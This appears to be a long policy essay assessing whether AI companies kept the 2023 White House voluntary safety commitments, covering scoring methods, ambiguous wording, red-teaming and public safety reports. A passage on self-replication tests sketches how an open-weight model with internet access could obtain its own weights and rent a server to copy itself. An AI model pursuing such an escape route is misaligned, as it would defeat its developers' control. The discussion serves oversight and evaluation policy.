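The White House text rarely specifies how much a company must do to keep a commitment. The researchers therefore took phrases word for word from the text and turned each into a yes-or-no question, or indicator. Commitment 1, for example, became three indicators: whether the company red-teams its models internally, whether it has outside experts do so, and whether the tests cover every risk that the text lists. Commitment 4 produced two indicators, and commitment 6 produced seven. With 30 indicators and 16 companies, the researchers had 480 company-indicator pairs to score.

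A company's overall score is the share of the 30 points it earned. Public reporting (Commitment 6) therefore counts for almost a quarter of the total, while outside reporting of flaws counts for about 7%. The White House did not rank the pledges this way. Commitment 6 weighs more only because its text lists more things a report should cover.

The researchers preferred yes-or-no indicators to graded ones because narrow questions leave less to the scorer's judgment, but this method gives no credit for partial efforts. Amazon described how it had red-teamed its models but did not publish the results, so it got the same zero for reporting on adversarial testing as Palantir, for which the researchers found nothing. The researchers acknowledged that such scoring can be reductive, and they published a reason for every score so that others could apply different criteria.

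The researchers also wrote a criterion for each indicator, and some were much harder to meet than others. A company could earn one point for reporting capabilities just by publishing documentation of what its flagship model could do. It also earned only one point for helping citizens understand AI, which required a sustained educational initiative covering the technology's nature, capabilities, limitations and impact.

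### Which documents counted

The researchers used only material that companies had deliberately published, such as blog posts, model cards, research papers, usage policies and bug bounty pages. They excluded press reports, leaks and outside analyses. They thought this was fairer, since each company could control its score by deciding what to publish. But the rule also excluded unfavorable evidence from other sources, so the former employee's Senate testimony about Meta's vanished teams, for example, could not affect Meta's score.

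Wang and colleagues were similarly generous when a company's conduct both supported and undermined a commitment. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with Thorn and the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, two organisations that fight child sexual abuse. It kept the point even though the researchers noted that end-to-end encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of such abuse. They gave every company credit for constructive steps to treat them all alike. They also admitted that cases like this made them question whether such high-level commitments are meaningful.

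The researchers first collected each company's main documents by hand. They then used a script to search Perplexity, an AI search service, for anything the company had done since the beginning of 2023 that might fit each indicator, and checked the pages it linked to. Finally, they compiled the sources for each of the 480 company-indicator pairs and scored from those. The language model helped find documents but did not award any points.

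The researchers reviewed hundreds of documents but warned that their collection was not exhaustive, partly because companies take documents down or bury them several layers deep on their websites. A company could therefore lose a point because its website was badly organised.

The search period began more than six months before anyone signed the commitments, so companies could earn points for things they were already doing. A few of the sources are even older. Meta's points for climate research and AI education are based on pages from 2022, and Salesforce's point for protecting children on an announcement from 2019. The companies may well have continued these activities, but the scores don't measure what changed after they signed.

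The researchers stopped collecting evidence on 31 December 2024. For indicators about a particular model, they judged each company on the model they considered its most prominent or most capable at that date. They used o1 for OpenAI, the newer version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet for Anthropic, Llama 3.3 for Meta and Phi-4 for Microsoft. This choice follows the commitments, which focus on each company's leading models, but it leaves out other models that may also be within scope. The scores also don't cover any models released after 2024.

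Some signatories had no obvious flagship model. For Palantir, the researchers used its AI platform, AIP, and for Scale AI they used Donovan, a product for planning military and intelligence operations. Scale AI red-teams other developers' models before release, but it got no point for internal red-teaming because the researchers found no description of it testing Donovan or any other model of its own.

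### From a phrase to a score

A yes-or-no answer can require a lot of judgment. The researchers turned Commitment 7 into four indicators, none specifically for managing risks. One is whether the company empowers its trust and safety teams, which is one of the promises in the commitment, but the White House did not explain what empowering a team involves.

To meet the study's criterion, a company must explicitly identify a trust and safety team. A general statement that safety matters is not enough. The company's documents must also indicate that the team has what it needs to deal with risks such as bias and misinformation. According to the study's main text, either adequate resources or authority is enough to show this, but the criterion in the appendix requires both.

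Two of the researchers then looked for evidence from each company, and only Google and Inflection got the point. For Google, Wang and colleagues cite trust and safety assessments before a model's launch, and teams allowed to use a full range of tools against malicious actors. For Inflection, the deciding evidence was a policy document that authorised its safety team to block malicious actors and put safeguards in place.

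Several of the fourteen companies that scored zero had something similar. OpenAI's board had formed a Safety and Security Committee, Microsoft had a responsible AI council, and Adobe had an AI ethics engineering team. Salesforce had paid for user research positions focused on trust and responsible AI. OpenAI's zero is defensible, since a board committee is not the same as staff who deal with abuse every day. Adobe's is a closer call because the company described a team and some of its work. It lost the point because the researchers found no clear evidence that the team had any power.

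Inflection earned only 11 points in the whole study, but one of them was on this indicator, for a practice that the researchers could not find at OpenAI, Anthropic or Microsoft. Inflection may have given its safety staff more authority than those companies did, or it may just have documented that authority more clearly.

The same two authors scored all 480 pairs independently and had to give a source and a quotation for every score. They agreed on 363 pairs, or 76%, and all four authors discussed the other 117 until they settled on a score. They also refined the criteria as disagreements came up. Wang and colleagues call the initial agreement substantial. It is clearly better than chance, but two people scoring by coin flip would agree on about half the pairs. A difference of one or two points between companies therefore means little.

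### The scores by company

The published scores range from 25 points out of 30 for OpenAI to four for Apple.

| Company | Score | Signed | Frontier Model Forum member |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83% | July 2023 | Yes |
| Anthropic | 80% | July 2023 | Yes |
| Google | 77% | July 2023 | Yes |
| Microsoft | 73% | July 2023 | Yes |
| Amazon | 67% | July 2023 | Yes |
| Meta | 67% | July 2023 | Yes |
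| IBM | 53% | September 2023 | No |
| Nvidia | 50% | September 2023 | No |
| Salesforce | 50% | September 2023 | No |
| Cohere | 43% | September 2023 | No |
| Adobe | 37% | September 2023 | No |
| Inflection | 37% | July 2023 | No |
| Palantir | 37% | September 2023 | No |
| Scale AI | 37% | September 2023 | No |
| Stability AI | 37% | September 2023 | No |
| Apple | 13% | July 2024 | No |

No company earned every point. OpenAI missed five: for having an insider-threat programme, reporting its model's limitations, reporting the model's appropriate uses, empowering a trust and safety team, and helping citizens understand AI. Anthropic finished one point behind, too small a gap to show that OpenAI kept its promises better. Apple's last place is clearer, but it had signed only five months before the researchers stopped collecting evidence, while the other companies had signed at least 15 months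 before.

Only IBM, Nvidia and Salesforce scored within five percentage points of the average. Six companies scored 67% or more, and most of the other ten scored below 45%.

The average also differs slightly between versions of the study. Wang and colleagues give 52% in an abstract for the NeurIPS conference, while the version published by another conference has 54% in its abstract and 53.3% in its text. The differences come mostly from a few revised scores. The companies received 251 of the 480 points (52.3%) in an earlier count and 256 (53.3%) in a later one. The published list of company scores averages 52.5% because it includes only some of the revisions.

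Three of the five extra points went to Palantir. In the detailed tables, Wang and colleagues gave the company full marks for protecting model weights because, to their knowledge, it does not develop frontier models. A company gets these default points when an indicator does not apply to it. They would raise Palantir's overall score from 37% to 47%, but the published list still shows 37%. The other two points were for sharing information with other companies. With or without the extra points, the average signatory had published evidence for a little over half of the indicators.

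One version of the text also gives Anthropic and Microsoft 83% and Google 80%. The scores for the individual indicators do not support those figures, and the published version corrects them.

### The scores by commitment

The averages for the eight commitments vary even more than those for the companies. The revised count changes only two of them.

| Commitment | Indicators | Average, earlier count | Average, revised count |
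|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Red-teaming | 3 | 35% | 35% |
| 2. Information sharing | 4 | 50% | 53% |
| 3. Model weight security | 3 | 17% | 23% |
| 4. Outside reporting of flaws | 2 | 34% | 34% |
| 5. Watermarking and provenance | 4 | 92% | 92% |
| 6. Public reporting | 7 | 64% | 64% |
| 7. Societal-risk research | 4 | 55% | 55% |
| 8. Society's greatest challenges | 3 | 35% | 35% |

The average score for watermarking was 92%, but half of the signatories got all four points by default because their flagship models don't generate images or sound. The researchers disclosed this and calculated an average of 84% for the other half, which is still higher than for any other commitment.

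Model weight security has the lowest average in both counts. The whole increase from 17% to 23% comes from Palantir's default points, not from better security. One company can move the average this much because it is based on only 48 scores.

On average, about half of the signatories satisfied each indicator. All sixteen described what their models could do, and all but Apple published a list of prohibited or inappropriate uses.

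Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the points for showing that their red-teaming covered all the risks in commitment 1 and for having agreements that let the US AI Safety Institute examine their models.

Wang and colleagues point out that companies benefit commercially from reporting capabilities. Companies probably also benefit from publishing prohibited uses, since this makes it easier to act against customers who ignore the prohibitions. They have much less to gain commercially from showing that they tested whether a model can copy itself. These incentives may explain some of the pattern, but the researchers did not test this, and the harder criteria for some indicators must explain some of it too.

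### Early signatories and Forum members

The first group averaged 69% and the second group 45%. The gap was wider between the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, which averaged 74%, and the other ten companies, which averaged 41%. The Forum members took the top six places.

These comparisons largely overlap, because the first group consists of the six Forum members plus Inflection. Only Inflection can therefore help separate the effect of signing early from that of membership. It scored 37%, level with four companies in the second group. This single case suggests that signing early did not by itself lead to a high score.

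Forum membership itself earned each member two points, one for sharing information with other companies and one for belonging to a forum that shares information about risks. Together, these points account for less than seven of the 34 percentage points between members and non-members.

The Forum has also published technical reports, but these are unlikely to explain why its members did better on something like bug bounties. Wang and colleagues note that the reports are intended partly to help companies comply with voluntary commitments. However, they concern safety frameworks for the most advanced models, which are central to the 2024 Seoul commitments rather than the White House ones.

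The researchers suggested that the first group scored higher because the commitments suited its business better. They thought its extra time to publish documents was another possible explanation, but both groups had had more than 15 months. The commitments' wording gives some support to the researchers' suggestion. The July version named GPT-4, Claude 2, PaLM 2, Titan and DALL-E 2 to indicate which models it applied to, and all five came from companies in the first group. A promise to red-team a new model for biological risks also suits OpenAI better than Salesforce.

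Another possibility is that the leading developers publish more about AI. They have research teams that write long technical reports, and they face more questions from governments and journalists. A study that scores companies on their documents can't easily distinguish a company that does more from one that writes more down.

### Three recommendations

Wang and colleagues made three recommendations to governments that want similar promises from companies. One was to word each commitment precisely, stating its specific goal and the evidence that would show a company had met it. Commitment 1, for instance, could have specified how much internal and external red-teaming it required, and Commitment 7 could have defined what protecting children involves. The researchers point out that a company might stop its models from generating abuse material or monitor how young children use its chatbot,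 which are very different tasks. Officials could put such details in an appendix to keep the main text readable.

The study's own scoring is good evidence for this recommendation. Two people who had studied the commitments closely disagreed on almost a quarter of the scores, and the researchers named ambiguous wording as a core reason. But the White House persuaded fifteen companies to sign within two months, and some might have refused if the commitments had specified exactly how much they had to do.

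The researchers also wanted governments to fit commitments to each company's role. A government could write separate pledges for individual companies, or for each layer of the supply chain, such as the firms that develop models or the platforms where people share what the models produce. The 2024 White House commitments on image-based sexual abuse gave Meta and Microsoft different duties because they run different kinds of platform. Palantir's scores show the problem with giving every company the same pledges. It scored 0% for model weight security in one count and 100% in the other, and the public can't learn anything useful about its behavior from either figure.

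The researchers' remaining recommendation was that the public should be able to verify what companies do. They suggested regular reports in a standard format that match a company's actions to each of its commitments. Readers could then see when a company had reported nothing for a commitment, though a company could still describe its security in general terms and keep the details secret.

Independent auditors could check some of those details. The September 2026 accord provides for such auditors, but it will meet this recommendation only if someone publishes their findings.

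## What the hedged wording requires

To decide whether a company tested a model properly, an assessor first needs to know whether the commitments covered that model. That depends on the scope clause, which differed between the two groups of companies that signed. In the White House's July 2023 text, pledges about particular models apply only to generative models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", with GPT-4 given as one example of that frontier. In the September text, they apply only to models more powerful than the company's own most advanced one.

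### Which models the clauses cover

A model can fall under one clause but not the other. IBM signed the September version, and its Granite 3.0 models of 2024 were probably the best it had made, so it had to red-team them and report on them. If it had signed the July version, it would not have had to do either, because the models fell well short of GPT-4.

The word "current", which appears in both clauses, is harder to interpret. It could refer to the day a company signed or the day it releases a new model. *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* (2023), a note by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, describes the commitments as forward-looking and limited to "the next generation" of models, which fits a benchmark fixed in July 2023. But a company could also argue that the benchmark moves as more advanced models are released.

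Some made-up numbers show how much this matters. Suppose GPT-4 scored 100 on a scale of overall power when the companies signed.

| Release | July clause, fixed benchmark | July clause, moving benchmark | September clause, fixed benchmark | September clause, moving benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A small company, whose best model scored 60 at signing, releases one that scores 75 | Not covered | Not covered | Covered | Covered |
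| The same company then releases a cheaper model that scores 70 | Not covered | Not covered | Covered | Not covered |
| A large company, whose best model scored 100 at signing and now scores 150, releases one that scores 130 | Covered | Not covered | Covered | Not covered |

OpenAI was in a position much like the large company's in April 2025, when it launched GPT-4.1 without its usual safety report. AllSides (2025), excerpting a TechCrunch article, quotes a spokesperson as saying that "GPT-4.1 is not a frontier model". That would be a good excuse if the frontier moves as new models come out, because OpenAI had already released stronger reasoning models such as o1, but a poor one if the July clause fixed the frontier at GPT-4, which GPT-4.1 surpassed.

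The fixed reading is better. The July clause illustrates the frontier with "currently released models" and names five of them, so its drafters seem to have had a particular moment in mind. Under a moving benchmark, a company whose models always came a close second would, oddly, never have to test any of them. The main objection to a fixed benchmark is that it excludes almost nothing, since even small, cheap models can now beat GPT-4. But the commitments still leave out trivial updates, because commitment 1 covers only "major" releases and commitment 6 only "significant" ones. OpenAI therefore probably owed the public a report on GPT-4.1.

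Neither clause specifies how to measure "overall" power. If a company releases a model that is better at programming but worse at most other things, nobody can say for certain whether it is in scope. The Trump administration has since chosen a narrower measure for a voluntary review of new models before release. In *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？*, a report for the Chinese business news outlet Yicai, 高 (2026) explains that officials use a classified benchmark of cyber abilities to decide which models the review covers, and that it leaves out models whose weights anyone can download. According to Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026), the administration does not plan to publish the framework, so outsiders can't check companies against its threshold, even if that threshold is exact.

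The scope clause limits only some of the eight commitments. It applies "where commitments mention particular models", which is best read as covering promises about individual models or releases. Read literally, the clause would have no effect, because none of the commitments names a model. Only commitments 1, 3, 4, 5 and 6 use the words "in scope" or "within scope". A company that never builds anything better than GPT-4 has therefore still promised, under the other three, to join a safety forum, advance privacy and support training for workers.

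In CNAS's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), Tim Fist, a fellow at the think tank, pointed out another gap in the July clause, which seemed to exclude specialised systems that lack GPT-4's breadth, however dangerous they might be in their own field. Fist thought such systems needed regulation too, but that it would be almost impossible to get promises from every company that could build them because there were so many.

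Wang and colleagues largely avoided these problems by scoring only flagship models, but a flagship can still be out of scope. Microsoft signed the July version, and its flagship in the study, Phi-4, was a small model, well behind the industry's best in December 2024 and arguably no better overall than GPT-4, so Microsoft may have had no duty to publish a report on it.

### Four kinds of hedge

Even when a model is clearly in scope, the assessor has to work out what the company promised to do with it. The drafters used weak verbs, conditions, alternatives and undefined standards, some of which weaken the pledges much more than others.

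| Hedge | Wording | An act that keeps the pledge | An act that breaks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak verb | "Work toward information sharing" (commitment 2) | Holding regular talks with rivals about how to share new jailbreaks, even if the talks get nowhere | Refusing all contact with other companies and governments about risks |
| Weak verb | "Commit generally" to protecting children (commitment 7) | Running one filter for child abuse images | Nothing, short of making no effort at all |
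| Condition | "Where relevant to the model's capabilities and use case" (commitment 1, September) | Not testing an image generator for self-replication | Not testing a powerful coding model for hacking ability |
| Condition | "To the extent that these are responsible to publicly disclose" (commitment 6) | Withholding results that would help someone make a pathogen | Leaving out bias tests because the results are embarrassing |
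| Alternative | A bounty, contest or prize, "or" AI systems in an existing bounty (commitment 4) | Adding a chatbot to a ten-year-old bounty programme | Offering only a bounty for flaws in the company's website |
| Undefined standard | "Appropriately secure environment" (commitment 3) | Keeping unreleased weights on isolated servers that record every access | Keeping them on a shared drive that any employee can copy |

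The weak verbs undermine the commitments most because they replace a promise to achieve something with a promise to try. "Commit generally" is the weakest. If an assessor can't describe a realistic way to break a pledge, a finding that a company kept it is almost worthless. Wang and colleagues seem to have recognized this problem when scoring commitment 7, since they settled for a "minimum viable standard". Other sentences contain no promise at all, so no conduct could breach them. In commitment 6, for instance, companies "acknowledge that users should understand" the limits of AI systems.

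Conditions are reasonable in principle, but the company usually judges for itself whether they apply. This matters less for the disclosure condition in commitment 6, because the drafters limited it to dangerous capabilities, so a company can't use it to justify hiding a model's ordinary weaknesses.

The September text has a more worrying condition, which requires information sharing through the forum in commitment 2 to be consistent with "privacy laws, regulations and contractual obligations". Companies write their own contracts, so a company could sign a confidentiality agreement with a customer and then cite it as a reason for not warning anyone about a flaw. The same phrase appears in commitment 1, but there it qualifies only the companies' understanding that red-teaming is essential, not the duty to red-team, which comes two sentences later.

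The alternatives are mostly harmless, because each method a company can choose is specific enough for an outsider to check. But they complicate scoring. Wang and colleagues gave separate points for the two routes in commitment 4, so a company could meet the commitment by one route and score only 50%.

Undefined standards are clear only in extreme cases. Most people would agree that weights on an open shared drive are not "appropriately secure", but security experts could disagree about whether a company's servers are good enough to stop a foreign intelligence service. Fist warned that in security especially there is "a big difference between doing something on paper" and doing it well enough to reduce the risk. Commitment 3 does set a standard for insider-threat programmes, which must match the protection for a company's most valuable trade secrets. But a company that protects those secrets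 poorly could meet the standard without protecting its model weights any better.

Anyone who scores companies against an undefined standard has to define it, and the results can be uneven. Wang and colleagues interpreted a "detailed" red-teaming regime as a structured, organised exercise with outsiders. Salesforce reported two external exercises but got no point because the researchers could not tell how structured they were. Scale AI and Stability AI each got the point for taking part in the 2023 Generative AI Red Teaming Challenge. Taking part in one event does not seem to be better evidence of a "multi-faceted, specialized, and detailed" regime than running two exercises.

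The researchers' standard for watermarks was more lenient than the commitment's. The commitment calls for "robust" mechanisms, and two of their indicators have the word in their names. But their criteria require only that a company develop and use a watermarking or provenance system, so a watermark that disappeared whenever someone cropped the image could pass.

The September 2026 accord uses the word "robust" again. Duball reports that the six signatories agreed to "robust internal controls". The accord's auditors may now have to decide what the word means, which nobody did in 2023.

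### The letter and the purpose

A company could test a new model carefully, find that it gives useful help with making a nerve agent, and release it anyway without breaking the literal terms of its promise to red-team the model. Ee and O'Brien, in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, a post for the research group GovAI, pointed out that the commitments don't explicitly connect red-teaming results to the decision to release a model. Nor do they require a company to brief its senior staff on the results, or to let outsiders test the final version rather than an earlier one. But the release would break the promise if we read it by its purpose, because the point of looking for dangers is to do something about them.

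The July text offers some support for reading the commitments by their purpose. Its preamble gives companies a duty to ensure that products are safe before release and to publish what their assessments find, and it doesn't limit either duty to frontier models. On this view, OpenAI's argument about whether GPT-4.1 was a frontier model is irrelevant, because the public had the same interest in knowing whether it was safe either way.

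But the preamble is weaker evidence than it looks, because the White House stated those duties itself, before listing the companies' promises. It also called the commitments a "first step toward living up to that responsibility", which implies that a company could keep all eight and still fall short of the full duty. The September text has no such preamble, so a critic of Adobe or Nvidia has less evidence to cite.

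An assessor can respect both the words of a commitment and their purpose by using the purpose only to choose between meanings the words allow. "Current" could mean two things, and the reading that requires safety tests for more models fits the purpose better. But no phrase in commitment 1 could mean "do not release a dangerous model", so the company in the example has behaved recklessly without breaking that commitment. This approach will sometimes clear a company that has done something terrible, but it keeps the verdict on whether a company kept its promise separate from opinions about what it should have promised.

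In a contract dispute, a judge would choose between the readings, but nobody has that role for the voluntary commitments. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), a paper on the weaknesses of AI governance, rates frontier developers' voluntary commitments, including those of 2023, as the weakest institutional design in its sample, and notes that the developers don't have to justify their safety decisions before any forum. A deception case at the Federal Trade Commission might eventually produce a ruling on some of the wording, but until then a company can use whichever reading suits it.

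### The case for loose wording

Vague promises have some advantages. The signatories admitted in the commitments that red-teaming is "an open area of scientific inquiry", and Caleb Withers, another CNAS researcher, wrote in 2023 that there was no straightforward way to find all of a model's dangerous abilities. If the White House had prescribed a fixed set of tests that summer, companies might still be running them on systems that now work for hours on their own. Wang and colleagues also accept that voluntary measures let companies try different methods and think about more than their legal risk.

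Another reason is that the companies make different products. A chatbot developer and a maker of image-editing software need different tests, and rules detailed enough for one would be irrelevant to the other.

Some complaints about vagueness are unfair. *Biden makes new deal with leading AI companies*, a post by the law firm Slaughter and May, objects that the testing pledge doesn't go into detail about what the testing will look like or who will do it. But the full text requires both internal testing and testing by independent experts, and lists five areas of risk. It leaves out how much testing is enough, which is a more serious gap.

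Wang and colleagues reply that officials could have kept this flexibility and still told companies what they wanted from them. They are right, as commitment 5 shows. It leaves the method of marking content open but specifies what the mark must identify. For red-teaming, the White House could have asked companies to pledge to publish the number of outside testers, the hours they spent and the risks they examined. That pledge would have left the methods to the companies, and it would not have gone out of date as testing improved.

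However, some companies might not have signed more precise commitments. In Tech Brew's *The problem with Big Tech's voluntary AI safety commitments*, the linguist Emily Bender suggested that the vagueness could reflect what the companies were willing to accept. She thought the government should not be compromising with companies at all. Her explanation is plausible but hard to test without records of the negotiations. If she is right, the realistic alternative to eight vague pledges may have been three or four precise ones, which might have been worth more.

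### Did every company promise the same thing?

Wang and colleagues also criticise the White House for a "one-size-fits-all approach" that gave sixteen very different companies essentially the same pledges. Summaries of the commitments give that impression. Akin's *White House Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional AI Companies*, another law firm's account, lists internal and external testing, insider-threat safeguards and content labels among the September pledges, and the same list would also describe the July pledges.

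The full September text is less uniform. It includes a statement, absent from the July text, that "different AI actors have different responsibilities depending on their roles" in developing AI. It also bases the scope on each company's own best model and allows companies to skip red-teaming for risks that aren't relevant to what a model can do. The White House evidently knew it was now dealing with more than a handful of frontier developers.

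These changes only partly address the criticism, because the text doesn't specify which responsibilities go with which role. Palantir couldn't tell from it whether commitment 3 required anything of a company that mostly uses other people's models. The scope clause doesn't settle this, because it compares a new model with the company's most advanced one, and such a company may not have one. Wang and colleagues gave Palantir default points for commitment 3 but gave Scale AI none, although they scored both companies on products built around AI rather than on their own models.

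The researchers applied the same standard to both groups of companies when scoring which risks their red-teaming covers, although the White House had not. They quote the July wording, without the September phrase "where relevant to the model's capabilities and use case", and require full coverage of every listed risk. None of the eight companies in the second group got the point. This may be fair for some of them, as the researchers found no evidence of testing for specific risks. But to get the point, Adobe would have had to test whether Firefly, its image generator, could copy itself, and the version Adobe signed almost certainly didn't require that.

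## Safety testing and public reports

Companies test their models in private, so outsiders have to judge commitment 1, on red-teaming, mostly from the public reports promised in commitment 6. A company that tested thoroughly but published nothing would look the same to outsiders as one that hadn't tested.

### Why red-teaming got both a "good" and a 35%

Heikkilä's review rated red-teaming "good" in July 2024, but the signatories averaged 35% on it when Wang and colleagues scored evidence up to the end of that year. Nothing suggests that testing got worse in between. Part of the gap comes from which companies were assessed. The six that answered Heikkilä averaged 67% in the later study, and the other ten signatories averaged 17%.

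Stricter criteria explain much of the rest. To earn the point for internal red-teaming, a company had to distinguish its own staff's tests from outsiders' tests and show that its staff had covered misuse, societal risks and national security. Seven companies did. Of the nine that didn't, six had described some red-teaming. Adobe tested its Firefly image generator in-house, for example, and Apple described manual and automated attacks on its models, but neither named the risks it was looking for. The other three, Cohere, Palantir and Scale AI, gave no sign of having red-teamed their models internally.

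Commitment 1 names those three areas, so it was fair to ask about them, though a company could have tested for all three without saying so.

Eight companies earned the point for external red-teaming, which required a structured exercise with outside experts. Four of them (Cohere, Nvidia, Scale AI and Stability AI) earned it only for taking part in the 2023 Generative AI Red Teaming Challenge. Without those four points, the average for commitment 1 would have been 27%. IBM hired an outside firm to red-team its Granite models but didn't earn the point, because it didn't explain how the firm had done the testing.

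Some of the zeros for external testing are doubtful. Amazon and Microsoft had both told Miller that they ran external tests, but the researchers could not use statements to journalists. They found no clear public evidence that outsiders had red-teamed Microsoft's models. They recorded "no relevant evidence" for Amazon, but they mentioned in their notes on a different indicator that Amazon's published technical report describes external red-teaming. Amazon might still have scored zero because the description lacked detail.

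The hardest point to earn was for covering every risk listed in the commitment, and only OpenAI and Anthropic got it. Google had tested for weapons risks and societal harms, but it missed the point because the researchers found nothing on what its models could do when connected to other tools. OpenAI's report on its o1 model covered the whole list. The researchers' reason for giving Anthropic the point is weaker, since it mentions national security, weapons, and trust and safety, but neither tool use nor self-replication. Elsewhere they credit Anthropic with publishing tests of autonomous replication, so it may deserve the point, but the reason they gave does not meet the standard they applied to Google.

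None of the three indicators measures how good the tests were, so a company that gave its testers two days could score as well as one that gave them two months.

### Can a model copy itself?

Amazon, Meta and Microsoft all lost the coverage point at least partly because the researchers found no tests for self-replication. Meta and Microsoft had already faced this criticism in Transformer in July 2024. Meta said it tested for autonomous hacking instead, and Transformer published no reply from Microsoft. Five months later, the public evidence still showed no self-replication tests at either company. Microsoft's red-teaming framework, PyRIT, covered a broad range of risks but not model autonomy or self-replication.

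Meta's substitute test gives some evidence of whether a model could copy itself. The model would have to obtain its own weights, find a computer powerful enough to run them, and start the copy there. Hacking ability helps with the first two steps, so a model that is very bad at hacking would probably struggle to escape from a well-guarded company.

Meta published the weights of its Llama models, so a Llama model with internet access could download its own weights without hacking anyone, and it might rent a server instead of breaking into one. Meta therefore had more reason than most companies to test self-replication directly. Microsoft can at least argue that the commitment didn't cover Phi-4 because the model was too weak.

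### GPT-4o's week of tests

OpenAI got full marks for red-teaming in the 2025 study, but it also drew the best-known complaint about rushed tests. Transformer cites a *Washington Post* article reporting that the company finished internal testing of its GPT-4o model in one week. An OpenAI whistleblower told the newspaper that the company had planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe, and said, "We basically failed at the process." Another employee denied that the company had been negligent.

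Commitment 1 sets no minimum time for tests, so a week of testing does not in itself break it. Automated tests can run quickly, and a company may have tested earlier versions of the same model for months. But human experts need longer to think of new ways to misuse a model, and engineers then need time to fix what the experts find.

Planning the launch party before the test results came in is a more serious warning sign than limiting the tests to a week. If OpenAI had already settled the launch date, the results were unlikely to change its decision. That would have defeated the purpose of testing before release, even if OpenAI kept its literal promise.

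None of this could have lowered OpenAI's score, because Wang and colleagues excluded press reports and scored o1 instead of GPT-4o. Readers of a model card can't easily detect the problem, because companies did not promise in commitment 6 to publish how much time testers had or when managers set the launch date.

### What the public reports left out

The average for commitment 6 was much higher, at 64%, but it conceals a sharp split between the seven points available.

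| What the company published about its flagship | Companies credited, out of 16 |
|---|---|
| Capabilities | 16 |
| Inappropriate uses | 15 |
| Limitations | 12 |
| Appropriate uses | 12 |
| Effects on societal risks such as bias | 7 |
| Safety evaluations for severe risks | 5 |
| Results of adversarial testing | 5 |

Companies earned 86% of the first four points, which cover what a model can do and what people should use it for. They earned only 35% of the last three, which cover risks and tests, and also scored 35% on red-teaming.

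A company has to describe what its model can do in order to sell it, but it has much less incentive to publish the results of adversarial tests. Customers and rivals would learn where the product fails, and a detailed account of a successful attack can help someone repeat it. The company could still publish how often testers got past its safeguards without explaining how they did it.

Anthropic, IBM, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI were the five companies that got the point. Amazon, Apple, Google and Meta got zero because, in the researchers' view, they had described adversarial testing without reporting the results. Apple's zero is debatable, because the researchers also noted that it published response rates to adversarial prompts, which appear to be results.

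The researchers awarded the safety-evaluation point only for tests of severe risks, such as help with chemical or biological weapons. Tests for offensive language and bias did not count, so Cohere, IBM, Microsoft and Nvidia did not get the point, although all four had published other safety results. This is a reasonable reading of a commitment that mentions "dangerous capabilities", but it is harsh on companies whose models were probably too weak to help a weapons maker much. Only Anthropic and OpenAI earned both this point and the one for adversarial results.

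### Missing and late reports

A company can also release a model with no report at all, as OpenAI did with GPT-4.1, saying it was not a frontier model. A missing report is harder to notice than the gaps behind the low score for adversarial results, because readers have to realize that a report should exist, whereas they can see what a published one leaves out.

Late reports are harder to judge because commitment 6 has no deadline. A company that releases a model in March and publishes its safety report in May has arguably kept the commitment. But people will have used the model for two months without the information, and outside researchers will have had no chance to question the tests before the release. This makes the report much less useful than one published with the model.

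State laws now cover the timing of reports. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) summarises laws in California, New York and Illinois that are either in force or due to take effect. They require large frontier developers to publish a report before or when they deploy a new or substantially modified frontier model. The report must summarise the company's assessment of catastrophic risks, give the results, and explain how far outside evaluators took part. These legal requirements don't replace the voluntary commitment 6, which also covers fairness and bias.

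One model's report may also depend on an earlier model's report. To describe how Google tested Gemini 3.1 Pro, the institute took some details from a report on the earlier Gemini 3 Pro. Relying on the earlier report saves Google from repeating itself, and the two models may be similar enough to justify it. But under commitment 6, companies promised a report for every significant release, and readers of the newer model's card have to work out which of the older results still apply.

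### The tests that companies described in 2026

The Future of Life Institute is a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. For the July 2026 edition of its index, seven outside experts graded nine companies in six areas. They used 37 indicators, public evidence up to 3 June 2026, and survey replies from five of the companies. The experts could choose how much weight to give each indicator, and a company's overall grade is an average across the six areas.

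The index does not assess the White House commitments, and it covers only four of the sixteen signatories. Some of its indicators, such as whether a company endorsed a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence, are unrelated to the 2023 commitments. Its most useful area for judging commitment 1 is risk assessment, which covers a company's own safety tests, outside testing and independent review.

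| Company | Model examined | Overall grade | Risk assessment | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.7 | C+ | C+ | B+ |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 | C | C+ | B- |
| Google DeepMind | Gemini 3.1 Pro | C | C+ | B- |
| Meta | Muse Spark | D+ | D+ | D+ |

The experts gave these low grades against an absolute standard of safety, which is higher than what the companies promised in 2023. The grades also don't reflect how much the companies now publish. In 2024 Meta described its adversarial tests of Llama 3.3 without giving the results. For Muse Spark, it published a safety report saying that, without safeguards, the model met Meta's own "high risk" threshold for chemical and biological threats. Meta judged that its safeguards reduced the risk to moderate or lower. Outsiders may doubt that judgment, but they have less reason to doubt the high-risk finding, which Meta had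 little to gain from disclosing.

In one of its biology tests, OpenAI compared GPT-5.5 with twelve experts with doctorates, using three troubleshooting questions on each of 52 laboratory protocols. An expert at the 80th percentile scored 36.4%. OpenAI treated the model as having "High" biological capability but not "Critical", the next level up. These details let readers dispute where the company drew the line, which they could not do when a company said only that it had tested for biological risk.

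Anthropic had nine biology and two chemistry experts test Claude Opus 4.7. They found it strong at bringing together published research and weak at work that needed new approaches. Anthropic said it was hard to be confident whether the model had crossed the company's threshold for helping with known weapons, so it applied stronger protections. In hacking tests, the model solved 96% of one standard set of challenges at the first attempt, and Anthropic acknowledged that the latest models score close to the maximum on tests of this kind. Even a full report of such a result can therefore tell readers little about what the model could do against a harder target.

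Google changed Gemini 3.1 Pro after the final round of safety evaluations, though it described the changes. The other three companies released the version they had tested. Commitment 1 doesn't clearly require companies to do this, but test results are easier to rely on when they come from the model people are using.

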